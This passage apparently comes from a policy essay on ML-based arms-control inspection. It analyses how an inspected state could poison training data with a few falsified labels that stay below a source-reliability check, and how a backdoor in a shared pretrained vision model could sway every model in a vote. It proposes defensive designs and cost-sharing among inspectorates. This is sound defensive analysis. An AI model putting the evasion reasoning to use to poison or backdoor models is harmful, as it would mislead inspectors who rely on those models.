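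However, the method is better at finding generally unreliable sources than sources that deliberately falsify a few labels. If a state falsified 26 of its 2,000 labels, any model's error rate on that source would change by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the state's data would keep a high weight and the 26 false labels would enter the training data.

Host data would be safer to use if a model trained on it could raise alarms but never cancel them. Inspectors would investigate a site if either this model or one trained only on independent data flagged it. Poisoned data could then waste the inspectors' time, but it could not hide a site that the independent model had flagged.

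### Influence that the source labels miss

The inspected state can influence a dataset that looks independent. For example, analysts who label satellite images may have read the state's declarations first. The inspectorate could have some analysts label the images without seeing the declarations, then compare their labels with those of the other analysts.

Ready-made models are a bigger problem. If all 100 models in a vote start from the same general vision model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. The guarantee would not apply, because it covers only the data that the inspectorate has divided into parts. Inspectors could use starting models from several developers in different countries, though these may have been trained on much of the same public data. Training small models from scratch would avoid this, but it would need more independent data, which the inspectorate probably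 doesn't have.

### Inspecting states with fewer resources

Some governments could collect far more independent data than others. A rich state may have its own satellites, intelligence agencies and AI chips. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, even a test laboratory with 100 chips would cost $3 million, not counting buildings, staff and electricity. A poorer state would have to rely on data from the inspected state or from an ally, and the ally might have its own reasons to exaggerate or overlook a violation.

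Governments could share the cost through a common inspectorate. It could treat each contributing government as a separate source and confine its data to a few parts of the vote, so that no government could decide the outcome alone. But if the inspected state were also a member, as states under IAEA inspection usually are, the inspectorate could not share its hidden test set with all its members. Poorer members would have to trust the inspectorate's staff to run the test honestly, or appoint a few experts, acceptable to all sides, to observe it.

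Sharing raw measurements would be easier. Thomas suggests using the copying device to let two inspectorates share one instrument. Each could then have its own signed copy of the data, so a poorer state would not have to rely on a richer one's account of the readings. The poorer state would still need people who could interpret the data, and training them might cost more than the device.
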